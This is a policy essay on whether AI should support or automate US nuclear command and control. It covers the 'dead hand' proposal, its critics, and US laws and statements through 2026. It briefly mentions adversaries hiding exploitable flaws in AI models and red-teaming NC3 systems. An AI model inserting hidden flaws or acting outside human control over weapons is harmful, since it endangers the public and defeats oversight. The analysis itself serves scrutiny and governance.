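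The candidates Reiner and Wehsener describe are mostly communications equipment. They include systems that modulate radio frequencies, process signals, and carry voice and data, such as submarine radio rooms. None of them decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Reiner and Wehsener also had not spoken to any designer who said they intended to use deep learning in these systems.

Reiner and Wehsener also give a larger figure, "93-plus" systems, which C4ISRNET's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020) shows is an extrapolation rather than a count. The specialists judged 39 percent of the 99 identified systems suitable, or about 39. Applying that share to the highest estimate of the total, 240, gives 93.6, while the lowest estimate, 107, gives about 42. The calculation assumes that the unidentified systems resemble those in public sources, which is doubtful because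 the unidentified ones are presumably more secret. But the figure could also be too low, because the count leaves out most space systems, many of which Reiner and Wehsener consider prime candidates.

A plausible candidate is a system that deep learning might improve, whether or not anyone should install it there. Reiner and Wehsener worry about errors building up as one system passes its results to the next. If forty systems worked in sequence, each passed on a correct result 99.9 percent of the time, and their failures were independent, the whole sequence would be right only about 96 percent of the time. Real NC3 has backup channels that would catch some of these errors, so the example shows only that a low error rate in each part does not guarantee a low one overall. Reiner and Wehsener also ask how deep learning would affect dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with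 two kinds of sensor. If similar software interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, the two might fail together.

C4ISRNET adds that machine learning could make rivals doubt that American NC3 would work, at least in the first years, because the technology opens new ways to attack a system. For example, an enemy could hide a flaw in a model and exploit it later. Deterrence depends on rivals believing that NC3 will work.

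Much of the later debate took up Reiner and Wehsener's question. In January 2025, CSIS held a public debate on how far NC3 should rely on AI (*PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) treated it as agreed that "everyone wants a human being to make the final call," and asked whether AI could streamline and secure the rest of the process. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise identifies benefits from AI in maintenance and operational planning, and puts meaningful human control first among five principles for its use.

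In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report that NC3 uses narrow AI tools, each built for one kind of task, such as monitoring, translation, predictive maintenance or training. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 sensors that used to feed separate systems. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have traditionally preferred software that always gives the same output for the same input and whose reasoning they can inspect, which is much harder with deep learning.

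The "at what risk" part of the question is still unanswered. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), published by Reiner's current organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, "much less for NC3." Without such a framework, officials can agree that AI belongs only where the risk is acceptable but have no common way to tell where that is.

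### Automation by degrees

In *'Skynet' Revisited*, written for the Arms Control Association in Washington, Klare (2020) accepts more of the diagnosis than O'Brien does. He writes that some new missiles could arrive in as little as five minutes and might carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, leaving defenders very little time to tell which. But he worries less about an explicit dead hand than about a series of modest improvements that would leave the president formally in charge while shifting most of the judgment to machines.

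Klare expects this to happen partly through decision aids. As sensors multiply, commanders receive more reports than they can absorb, so the Pentagon buys software to summarize the reports. Later versions would also assess the enemy's intentions and narrow the list of possible responses. The president would still give the order, but would rely on the software's summary of the situation and choose from the responses it had selected.

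Klare also expects automation to enter through conventional command networks. The Pentagon was developing Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a project intended mainly for conventional war, which would collect data from all the services' sensors and send it quickly to any unit that needs it. John Hyten, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an interviewer that JADC2 and NC3 were "intertwined" and that each had to inform the other. Klare infers that in a crisis, automated reports about conventional fighting would flow into the nuclear system and could raise its estimate of the nuclear threat. If Russia and China built similar systems, he fears, the machines might react to one another and escalate within minutes, as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes.

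Hyten's remarks support the link between the networks better than they support the rest of this forecast. He also said that parts of NC3 would have to stay separate, and he did not say that software would choose nuclear options. Klare acknowledges that neither the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review nor the later budget documents listed more automation as a goal, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected NC3 modernization to cost $77 billion over ten years. He explains the omission by noting that much of NC3 was already automated and that decision aids were still at an early stage. That may be right, but it makes his 2020 case largely a projection.

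Presidents already choose from the Black Book, a list of strikes that other people have narrowed. But its planners have months to prepare it, and an adviser can explain to the president why a particular strike is or isn't there. Software that rebuilt the list during an attack would take seconds, and perhaps nobody in the conference could say what it had removed or why.

This puts Klare at odds with the other critics as well as with Lowther and McGiffin. The decision aids he fears are close to what O'Brien recommends and what Farabaugh would sometimes allow. O'Brien's distinction between an aid and a decision-maker holds only if the president can question the aid's advice, but people under pressure tend to trust machines, and questioning advice gets harder as time runs short. If Lowther and McGiffin are right that a president may have six minutes to decide, Klare's objection to decision aids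 is stronger, because the president might do little more than confirm the aid's recommendation.

Some later evidence supports Klare's view. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center in 2019, wrote in 2025 that automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit. He considered AI in the intelligence systems, sensors and conventional networks around NC3 harder to guard against, because nuclear decision-makers may not know that it has shaped what they are told. He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon hired several large language model developers in 2025 to provide office assistants, then extended its ambitions to command-and-control decisions. This fits the early stages of Klare's forecast but does not establish that such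 tools help select nuclear options.

Specialists disagree about whether AI is already in NC3. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but Mishra and Reiner wrote that AI had been part of nuclear operations for decades. They count programs that follow fixed rules, such as older early-warning software, while Shanahan seems to mean newer learning systems. Anyone who wanted to limit gradual automation would first have to decide which of these the limit covers.

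### Who answers for a machine's launch

One of O'Brien's objections concerns accountability and does not depend on missile speeds or on how well the software works. He quotes an IBM training document from the 1970s, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, dates the document to 1979 and repeats an account that someone found the page among their father's work papers and that a flood later destroyed it. IBM's archives could not locate a copy. The document is therefore weak evidence of what IBM believed, and O'Brien's argument cannot rely on the company's authority.

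By this reasoning, whoever decides to kill millions of people with nuclear weapons must be someone others can hold to account. Nobody can hold a computer to account, so a computer must not make that decision.

Lowther and McGiffin could reply that, under their proposal, the president would have approved every response in advance, although they don't develop this argument. If the machine correctly detected a massive attack and ordered the retaliation that the president had chosen for that case, the president would be responsible for it, much as if the order had come that morning. O'Brien can hardly object to deciding in advance in itself, because he suggests sending American missile submarines to sea with a British-style letter of last resort.

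But such a letter leaves an important judgment to a person. The captain has to establish that the government is gone, and can wait, try the radio again, or refuse. Under the automatic system, the machine would establish the facts. A false alarm could then lead to a strike on a country that had not attacked, when the president had approved only retaliation. O'Brien's argument is strong here because advance approval makes the president answerable for the policy but leaves no person to judge whether the time has come to carry it out.

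Blame for a mistaken launch would be hard to assign among the president who adopted the system, the officers who certified it, and the programmers who wrote its criteria. Lawyers have discussed a similar problem with autonomous weapons in conventional war. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) uses the term "accountability gap" for the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible when they have little or no control over such weapons. An accident falls outside the definitions of war crimes if the people involved had no intent or knowledge.

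The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom that article replies, compares the machines' mistakes with human ones. The comparison weakens O'Brien's argument too. A president who launched today because of a false alarm would also have made an honest mistake. Since nobody can overrule the order, a court or legislature could hold the president accountable only afterward, and a nuclear war might leave none able to do so.

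Accountability may therefore do more good before an order than after it. A person who will have to answer for a launch, or live with it, has a reason to hesitate over a doubtful warning, whereas designers would have to build such caution into a machine. But the argument then depends on people judging such warnings better than machines do, which requires evidence about how well each performs. O'Brien also says that deciding on so many deaths must remain a human role, a moral premise that doesn't require such evidence. Defenders of the system could accept this premise and reply that the president fills the role by approving the responses in advance.

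It is also unclear how much a president would have to specify. A general instruction to retaliate if attacked would leave nearly every decision to the software. A president who also set Farabaugh's confidence threshold would knowingly accept some risk of error, and would be easier to hold responsible than one who let a contractor choose the number. Lowther and McGiffin do not require the president to approve the programmers' criteria. They also do not say whether a new president would have to renew the previous president's approvals, as each new British prime minister has to write new letters.

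The argument does less to address Klare's worry. In 2025 testimony that Mishra and Reiner quote, Strategic Command promised to keep AI subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans." A president who personally gives every order satisfies both that promise and O'Brien's rule, even if software has sorted the warnings and discarded most of the options.

### Strangelove and Skynet

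Lowther and McGiffin predicted that readers would compare their proposal to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the war computer in *WarGames* and Skynet in *The Terminator*, and wrote that this imagery was "quickly becoming reality." Field put Strangelove in his headline and also mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tangermann, drawing on Field's article, wrote that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to give an AI the "nuclear codes." More than half of the 17 reader comments under Field's article refer to a film, usually *The Terminator*.

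These films are about different machines. The doomsday machine retaliates automatically after a nuclear attack, but it fails to deter because its builders have kept it secret. Skynet is a superintelligent computer that decides to exterminate humanity. The computer in *WarGames* mistakes a real war for a game. Of the three, *WarGames* is by far the closest to the critics' main technical objection, that a machine might respond to an attack that isn't happening. Skynet was the most popular comparison but probably the least helpful, because O'Brien and Farabaugh feared an ordinary mistake by a machine with no aims of its own.

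The films also drew attention away from the rest of the article. Peter W. Singer, a defense analyst at the think tank New America, told Motherboard that some of the article's ideas belonged in "bad science fictionland," but preemption stood out to him. He thought it reckless to lower the threshold for nuclear use, particularly under the president at the time. Motherboard reported this but built its story around the AI proposal, which it called a terrible idea. Preemption got far less scrutiny, even though it needs no new technology and a president could adopt it sooner than engineers could build an automatic launch system.

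Specialists complained about the films but kept referring to them. Reiner and Wehsener wanted a debate "beyond Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets," and thought that people who dismissed the subject as a Hollywood delusion were missing the AI already in NC3. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) introduced the Pentagon AI chief's rejection of the idea with references to *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, though he complained at the same event about "Hollywood-driven" fears. O'Brien and Klare both put Skynet in their titles, though Klare explained that no Pentagon plan resembled it. In 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still mentioned Strangelove and Skynet to insist that automated launch is not science fiction.

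The jokes about the proposal brought Lowther and McGiffin readers and gave them something easy to criticize. In his reply, Lowther could complain about the jokes without having to explain who would be responsible for a mistaken launch.

### The positions side by side

The table compares the original proposal with the positions of its four main critics. The critics largely agree on whether a machine may order a launch, but their reasons differ.

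| | Is time shrinking? | Should AI support NC3? | May a machine order a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowther and McGiffin | Yes, perhaps to six minutes for a decision | Yes | Possibly, from responses the president approved in advance |
| O’Brien | Not in a way that matters | Yes, above all to sort intelligence | No; nobody can hold it accountable, and it may misread a crisis |
| Farabaugh | Possibly | In some limited roles | No; people have caught errors that machines passed on |
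| Reiner and Wehsener | No firm position | Yes, where the risk is acceptable | They see no need for it |
| Klare | Yes | Only with great caution, because aids can take over the judgment | No; humans must keep ultimate control |

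## How US officials and Congress responded

In September 2019, the month after Lowther and McGiffin published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand,'" Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan rejected their proposal at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University. Shanahan led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. He said he had read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he told the conference, according to Breaking Defense.

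Shanahan had founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI program, and he told the same audience they would find "no stronger proponent" of AI across the department. Nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. He called it "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was immature and the military would need a lot of time to test it.

In 2019 Shanahan argued both that the technology was immature and that the decision belongs to humans by its nature, but he did not say which reason mattered more. The first objection weakens as AI improves, as Lowther argued in his reply a few weeks later, while the second applies however good the software becomes.

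His answer also carried limited authority because the center had no part in modernizing NC3. Its first projects predicted breakdowns in helicopter engines and mapped natural disasters.

General John Hyten, who headed Strategic Command for most of 2019, sounded more welcoming, saying that AI could play an important part in NC3. His statement is compatible with Shanahan's, because Shanahan was rejecting a machine that orders retaliation, while Hyten was talking about the whole system. NC3 also includes sensors, radios and planning tools, and software can sort radar data or route messages without ordering a launch. Reiner and Wehsener took the contrast between the two men as a sign of debate inside the Pentagon, and they probably did differ in enthusiasm, since Shanahan's caution covered nuclear command generally.

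Air University's repost of the article was not an endorsement, because military schools circulate arguments for officers to discuss, including arguments their service rejects.

### Human control becomes stated policy

Nothing public connects the article to the policies that followed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, traces them to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where he had worked. The commission's 2021 final report recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House that the United States promise not to use AI for such decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because those officials had "bigger fish to fry."

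If McGuire remembers correctly, automatic launch had so little support in the Pentagon two years after the article that officials saw no need to disown it.

The Nuclear Posture Review is an administration's main public statement about its nuclear forces. The 2022 edition commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. By 2019 the Pentagon had begun to speak of a human *on* the loop for other weapons, partly because tasks such as cyber defense move too fast to wait for a person, but the Review kept the stricter phrase for nuclear weapons. The commitment covers more than the president's order, because "informing" includes the warnings and advice a president receives and "executing" includes what happens after the decision. The Review does not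 define which actions are critical. Because it is a statement of policy, a president can abandon it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations. They made a political promise, rather than a treaty commitment, to maintain "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. As Shanahan points out, the paper never mentions AI. The promise therefore applies equally to an automatic system built from simple sensors and switches.

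The United States did not persuade a wider group of countries to make the same promise, or chose not to try. The State Department's original draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included almost the same sentence as a recommended practice, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan noted the deletion in 2025 and gave no reason for it. The deletion did not change American policy, but governments that endorsed the declaration made no promise about nuclear launch by doing so.

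In 2023, Democratic Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, also Democrats, joined Republican Representative Ken Buck in proposing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Unlike the Review, the ban would have bound later presidents until Congress repealed it. The bill did not become law.

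The Biden administration then made the Review's promise binding on national security agencies. Its October 2024 framework, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), prohibited them from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The agencies' chief AI officers could waive some of the framework's risk-management practices for up to a year at a time, but not the prohibitions. The nuclear prohibition applied only to agencies that used AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human, so an agency would not have broken the rule if its software gradually displaced human judgment without anyone intending it.

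In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2025). American officials had worked toward the statement for about two years. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. But both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, which he considers a success by the standards of US–Chinese arms control. The statement does not bind either country, and neither can easily check whether the other is complying, because both keep their military AI secret. It is also narrower than the Review, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the actions that inform or carry out that decision.

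A month later, Congress put human control into law through section 1638 of the annual defense authorization act. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text. Congress said that careful use of AI could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, but declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The safeguards it listed include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

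Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, described it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. That is true only of policies Congress has enacted, since the Review came two years earlier. The section is also weaker than its place in a statute suggests, because Congress wrote "should," set no penalty, withheld no money and required no report. A president who ordered an automatic launch system would contradict declared national policy but would not clearly violate a prohibition.

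The phrase about positive human actions may still prove useful. Vaddi reads it as requiring a person to act at later steps as well as when the president gives the order. For example, if a president delegated some decisions to a regional commander, that commander would also have to act.

### What the second Trump administration changed

In June 2026, the second Trump administration canceled the framework that had forbidden agencies to set up a system in which AI could order a nuclear launch. The administration has not publicly claimed a right to let AI order one.

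Officials in the second Trump administration at first repeated the existing position. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. His testimony described his intentions but created no legal duty. It also implied that AI would be used in the minutes before a decision, when Klare expects software to take over judgment. As Shanahan noted, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention further talks with China on AI, so it contained no visible follow-up to the Lima statement.

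In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo on military AI in general that prioritized speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its assertion that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The next month the Pentagon publicly disputed contract terms with the AI company Anthropic, including terms on autonomous weapons. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said during the dispute that a human must still be in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that no one was considering a policy to hand the decision to AI. This is the clearest statement of the administration's position, but it was a spokesperson's answer to reporters, and another spokesperson could change it.

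On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. In it, he complained that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy," and he rescinded Biden's AI memorandum "and associated guidance." Biden's memorandum had called for the 2024 framework, so the cancellation almost certainly covers the framework and its nuclear prohibition. The public text of Trump's memorandum contains no reference to nuclear weapons.

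That omission does not authorize automatic launch. Only Congress can repeal section 1638, and the memorandum does not rescind the Nuclear Posture Review by name. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain a new nuclear rule. Other parts of the memorandum point toward human control. It requires AI to respect the chain of command, defined as a "succession of individuals," and to be controllable, meaning that operators can monitor and correct it. Operators could not correct a mistaken launch, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile. A government lawyer could use these definitions to argue against automatic launch, but the argument would rest on inference, whereas Biden's framework addressed the subject explicitly.

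The memorandum also required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. The 2023 version requires systems to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Basumallik and colleagues, drawing on the Congressional Research Service, explain that this does not require a person to control each use, so someone can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The deputy secretary can also waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need.

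The directive would be a poor substitute for a specific nuclear rule. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose the responses and decide to put the system into service. The president's lawyers might argue that those decisions provided an appropriate level of human judgment, even if nobody reviewed the warning that triggered a launch.

### The bills of 2026

Congress has been the more active branch since then, though it has not enacted a law on the subject. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, did little on this point. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists, lists provisions on missiles, bombers and warheads but none on AI. Basumallik and colleagues list nearly two dozen AI provisions, none of them a new restriction on nuclear launch. The closest requires a committee of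 senior Pentagon officials to propose guardrails for advanced AI, including ways to maintain "appropriate human decision-making." The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would do the same and also bar using AI to select nuclear targets.

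The ban on target selection in Gillibrand's bill would cover much more than a dead hand. Planners could not use AI to choose the targets in the president's Black Book, even if people spent months checking them. One part of the bill forbids AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch, but another lists the same uses among those that a senior official must approve before the military deploys them. The ban would presumably prevail, but a final version would need to remove the contradiction.

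The approval process may matter more than the ban because it could also cover AI that doesn't launch weapons. Gillibrand's definition of high-consequence AI includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications." If the secretary of defense designated such uses, officials would need permission to put an AI model into a warning center. The Pentagon would also have to test these uses under realistic conditions, record how they might fail, and name the people accountable for them. It would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category.

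The proposal most likely to become law is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, which the committee finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit autonomy and AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The committee's Republican majority accepted this section, which largely follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI in targeting, generally favors autonomous weapons, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

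This would turn the policy of section 1638 into a prohibition. However, the full Senate had not passed the draft by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the House-passed version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and provisions often disappear at that stage. Basumallik and colleagues describe the House committee's language on autonomous weapons as much less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to preserve human command responsibility.

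### Which designs the rules would forbid

None of these documents would forbid officers with delegated authority from launching after a nuclear detonation, because humans would still take the last step. Presidents have kept that authority to themselves since the 1990s for other reasons. The documents also do not distinguish between a machine that launches on warning and one that waits for nuclear explosions, so the last column of the table applies to both automatic designs.

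| Document | Does it bind? | What it protects or forbids | Would it rule out automatic launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | As policy, until a president replaces it | Protects the human role in informing and executing presidential decisions | Yes |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | No; a political promise | Protects human control over the same actions | Yes |
| Political declaration, 2023 | No | Nothing on nuclear weapons | No |
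| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | No; never enacted | Would have barred spending on launch without meaningful human control | Yes, if enacted |
| Biden framework, October 2024 | It bound agencies until June 2026 | Forbade using AI to remove the human from those actions | Yes, while in force |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | No | Protects human control over the decision | Probably |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | A statute, but only a statement of policy | Protects human action in executing presidential decisions | Conflicts with it but sets no ban |
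| Cotton’s testimony, March 2025 | No | Promises that AI will stay subordinate to humans | Too vague to settle |
| Trump memorandum, June 2026 | Yes, on agencies | No nuclear rule in the public text | Not expressly |
| Slotkin and Gillibrand bills, 2026 | No; not enacted | Would forbid AI to execute a launch | Yes, if enacted |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No; not enacted by mid-October | Would forbid AI in a decision to initiate a launch | Very likely, if enacted |

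The entries are uncertain mostly because, in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president decides before the attack, and the machine detects the attack and sends the order. They could say that a human had still controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi promised, and had only made it early. The best reply is that the president approves a conditional rule, such as "if Russia attacks the missile fields, launch this strike," and the machine decides whether Russia has attacked them. I would be surprised if Chinese or American officials thought their statement allowed this, but its wording does not settle the matter.

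The Review's wording is harder to evade because it covers executing a decision as well as making it. A person would therefore have to act between the attack and the launch, even if the president had died. A machine carrying out an order the president gave beforehand would be executing a presidential decision. Without such an order, nobody with authority would have ordered the launch.

Rules that apply only to AI may also fail to cover a simple automatic launch system. A machine that launched missiles after detecting nuclear explosions could work with seismic and light sensors, a test of the radio links and a few fixed rules, much like the automatic stages of Perimeter. Whether it counted as AI would depend on how officials applied the definition in federal law. The Senate committee's draft mostly avoids this problem because it covers autonomy as well as AI.

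Even McGuire, who proposed the original promise, expects it to have limits in wartime. He told ChinaTalk that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that "all bets are off" once they start flying in either direction. He expects leaders to delegate decisions at that point, and he thinks AI might make some of them, possibly including decisions to use more nuclear weapons. Such delegation is hard to reconcile with the Review's "in all cases," and it would weaken the rule when a post-detonation system would operate.

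McGuire opposes an automated American retaliation system. He argues that leaving the first decision to the president has little downside, because the country has planned extensively for an attack on its leadership, while removing people would add substantial risk. He also says American commanders can trust their officers to carry out an order, and that Russia built Perimeter, its automated system, because it could not trust its own officers to do so. That explanation is doubtful, because by Hoffman's account officers still carried out Perimeter's last step.

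Other governments may use "human in the loop" and "human control" differently. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by these terms, so two governments could both promise human control and build quite different systems.

### The risk that is harder to forbid

By September 2025, Shanahan had retired from the Air Force, and his case against automatic launch no longer rested on the immaturity of AI. He accepted that AI would match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work, but he still wanted people to make the launch decision because he thought machines could not replicate moral judgment, common sense or an understanding of context.

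Shanahan thought automatic launch would be fairly easy to forbid. He worried more about AI that has no part in launch orders but influences what the president believes.

Suppose an image-recognition program wrongly labels a convoy of trucks as mobile missile launchers during a crisis. A language model includes the label in a summary of enemy activity, and an analyst uses the summary in a briefing. The president hears that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces. Every person in the chain has done their job, and the president alone decides what to do. The launch bans before Congress would not apply, because no AI decided on or executed a launch. The Review's word "informing" might cover this case, but only if someone recognized that the first program's output was critical to a nuclear decision.

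Shanahan thinks this kind of influence is hard even to trace. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors, networks and weapons feed into them or could. An error in one AI model can pass to another, and several models working together may produce results that nobody programmed or expected. He also doubts that language models have enough evidence to learn from, and better models would not fix this, because countries have used nuclear weapons in only two attacks and have seriously considered using them in few crises.

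Shanahan also expects that enforcing limits on AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, will be much harder than directing them toward a task. But he considers it equally dangerous for officers to dismiss a machine's correct warning because they prefer their own instincts.

He wants military and intelligence leaders to study how AI could affect nuclear decisions, both within NC3 and in the systems around it, and to have teams try to deceive or break those systems. He considers exercises and wargames necessary but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce all of NC3 in a real crisis. He wants the work to begin now because there may be no time during an attack to ask how AI shaped the intelligence given to the president.

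## Do new missiles leave the president too little time?

For much of the Cold War, land-based missiles could reach the United States in about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones in about 15. Lowther and McGiffin's claim that the president now has too little time therefore depends on the hypersonic cruise missile, with its six-minute flight time, and on weapons that sensors might miss.

Lowther and McGiffin use the six-minute figure in two senses. The RAND engineer they quote means the time from launch to impact. Later they write that a president may have at most six minutes to decide, but the time to decide is less than the flight time because detecting a missile and briefing the president also take time. Six minutes to decide is also a common estimate for any nuclear attack. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who described Perimeter in 1993, gave roughly that figure in Princeton Alumni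 Weekly's *Q&A* for a president who appears to be under attack.

### Glide vehicles

O'Brien replies to Lowther and McGiffin that over long distances a glide vehicle such as Russia's Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more warning. He offers no flight times to support this.

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares the calculated flights of a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass, launched on the same type of rocket over equal distances. The modeled glider, based on an experimental American vehicle called HTV-2, starts gliding about ten minutes after launch at roughly six kilometers per second. Air resistance halves its speed over 6,000 kilometers of gliding. A ballistic warhead meets almost no air for most of its flight, but on the usual fuel-saving path it climbs more than 1,000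 kilometers and so has farther to travel. An attacker can also fire it on a flatter, shorter path, called a depressed trajectory, but this reduces the missile's range or payload.

The results only partly support O'Brien. The glider arrives later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory but somewhat earlier than one on the usual path. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021) reports that the modelers estimated a flight from Russia to the United States at 25 minutes for the glider and 30 for the ordinary missile. A glider therefore gives leaders about five minutes less than the 30-minute missile in Lowther and McGiffin's article.

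Russia could save more time by firing an ordinary missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than the usual one. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) calculate that a missile from the Russian field closest to Washington would arrive in about 30 minutes on the usual trajectory and 21 on a depressed one, where it could carry 80 percent of the payload. Neither Russia nor China is publicly known to have tested a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory.

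Michael White, then the Pentagon's director of hypersonics research, accepted the flight times but told Breaking Defense that they were "not the relevant metric." In his view, Russia and China want gliders because they can maneuver past missile defenses. In *Hypersonic Weapons*, Wright and Tracy (2023) also name countering missile defenses as the main motive, and O'Brien notes that Vladimir Putin has openly said so. Gliders can still shorten warning time, but a loss of five minutes is modest.

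Gliders are also easier to detect than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. Satellites can detect the launch rocket's plume and then the glider itself, which friction with the air heats to well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American warning satellites, the Defense Support Program, could follow a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) could follow it for nearly the whole glide. By the time the glider became too cool for SBIRS to detect, it could turn aside by only about 200 kilometers. Because little about SBIRS is public, Tracy and Wright inferred its sensitivity from a 2004 study of a similar system.

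White answered that detecting a glider is much easier than tracking it precisely enough to shoot it down. Precise tracking matters more to an interceptor crew than to a president, who mainly needs to know that an attack is coming and how large it is. It would also matter more to an automatic system than to a president if the system had to match its response to the target.

O'Brien overlooks the more serious problem that a glider may delay leaders in confirming an attack by more time than it saves in flight. A low-flying glider stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is within a few hundred kilometers. At three kilometers per second, it would cross the last 500 kilometers in under three minutes. If it had steered around the northern radars, officers who wanted a radar to confirm the satellite report might get that confirmation too late to act on it.

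### Hypersonic cruise missiles

Lowther and McGiffin say a hypersonic cruise missile flies at Mach 5 and at altitudes of up to 100,000 feet, or about 30 kilometers. At that height, Mach 5 is about 1.5 kilometers per second, so the missile would travel about 540 kilometers in six minutes. A 7,500-kilometer flight from Russia to Washington would take about 83 minutes at that speed, if any such missile had the range. Tracy and Wright think these missiles are unlikely to match either the speed or the range of gliders.

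The six-minute figure therefore describes an attack from a ship, submarine or aircraft close to its target. Washington is exposed to such an attack because it is less than 200 kilometers from the Atlantic. Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska is about 1,300 kilometers from the nearest coast, so the same missile would need more than 14 minutes to reach it.

Ballistic missiles launched from nearby can also arrive very quickly. Wright and Fetter cite a 2005 test in which an American Trident submarine missile reportedly flew 2,200 kilometers on a depressed trajectory in 11 to 12 minutes. They note that a submarine making such an attack would have to come near the American coast, where the Navy could hunt it. A submarine carrying hypersonic cruise missiles would run the same risk.

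It is unclear how soon satellites would detect a hypersonic cruise missile. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider becomes too cool for SBIRS to detect when it slows to about 1.6 kilometers per second, close to Mach 5. But a cruise missile also has hot engine exhaust and needs a rocket to get up to speed, and the model includes neither.

### Weapons that sensors might miss

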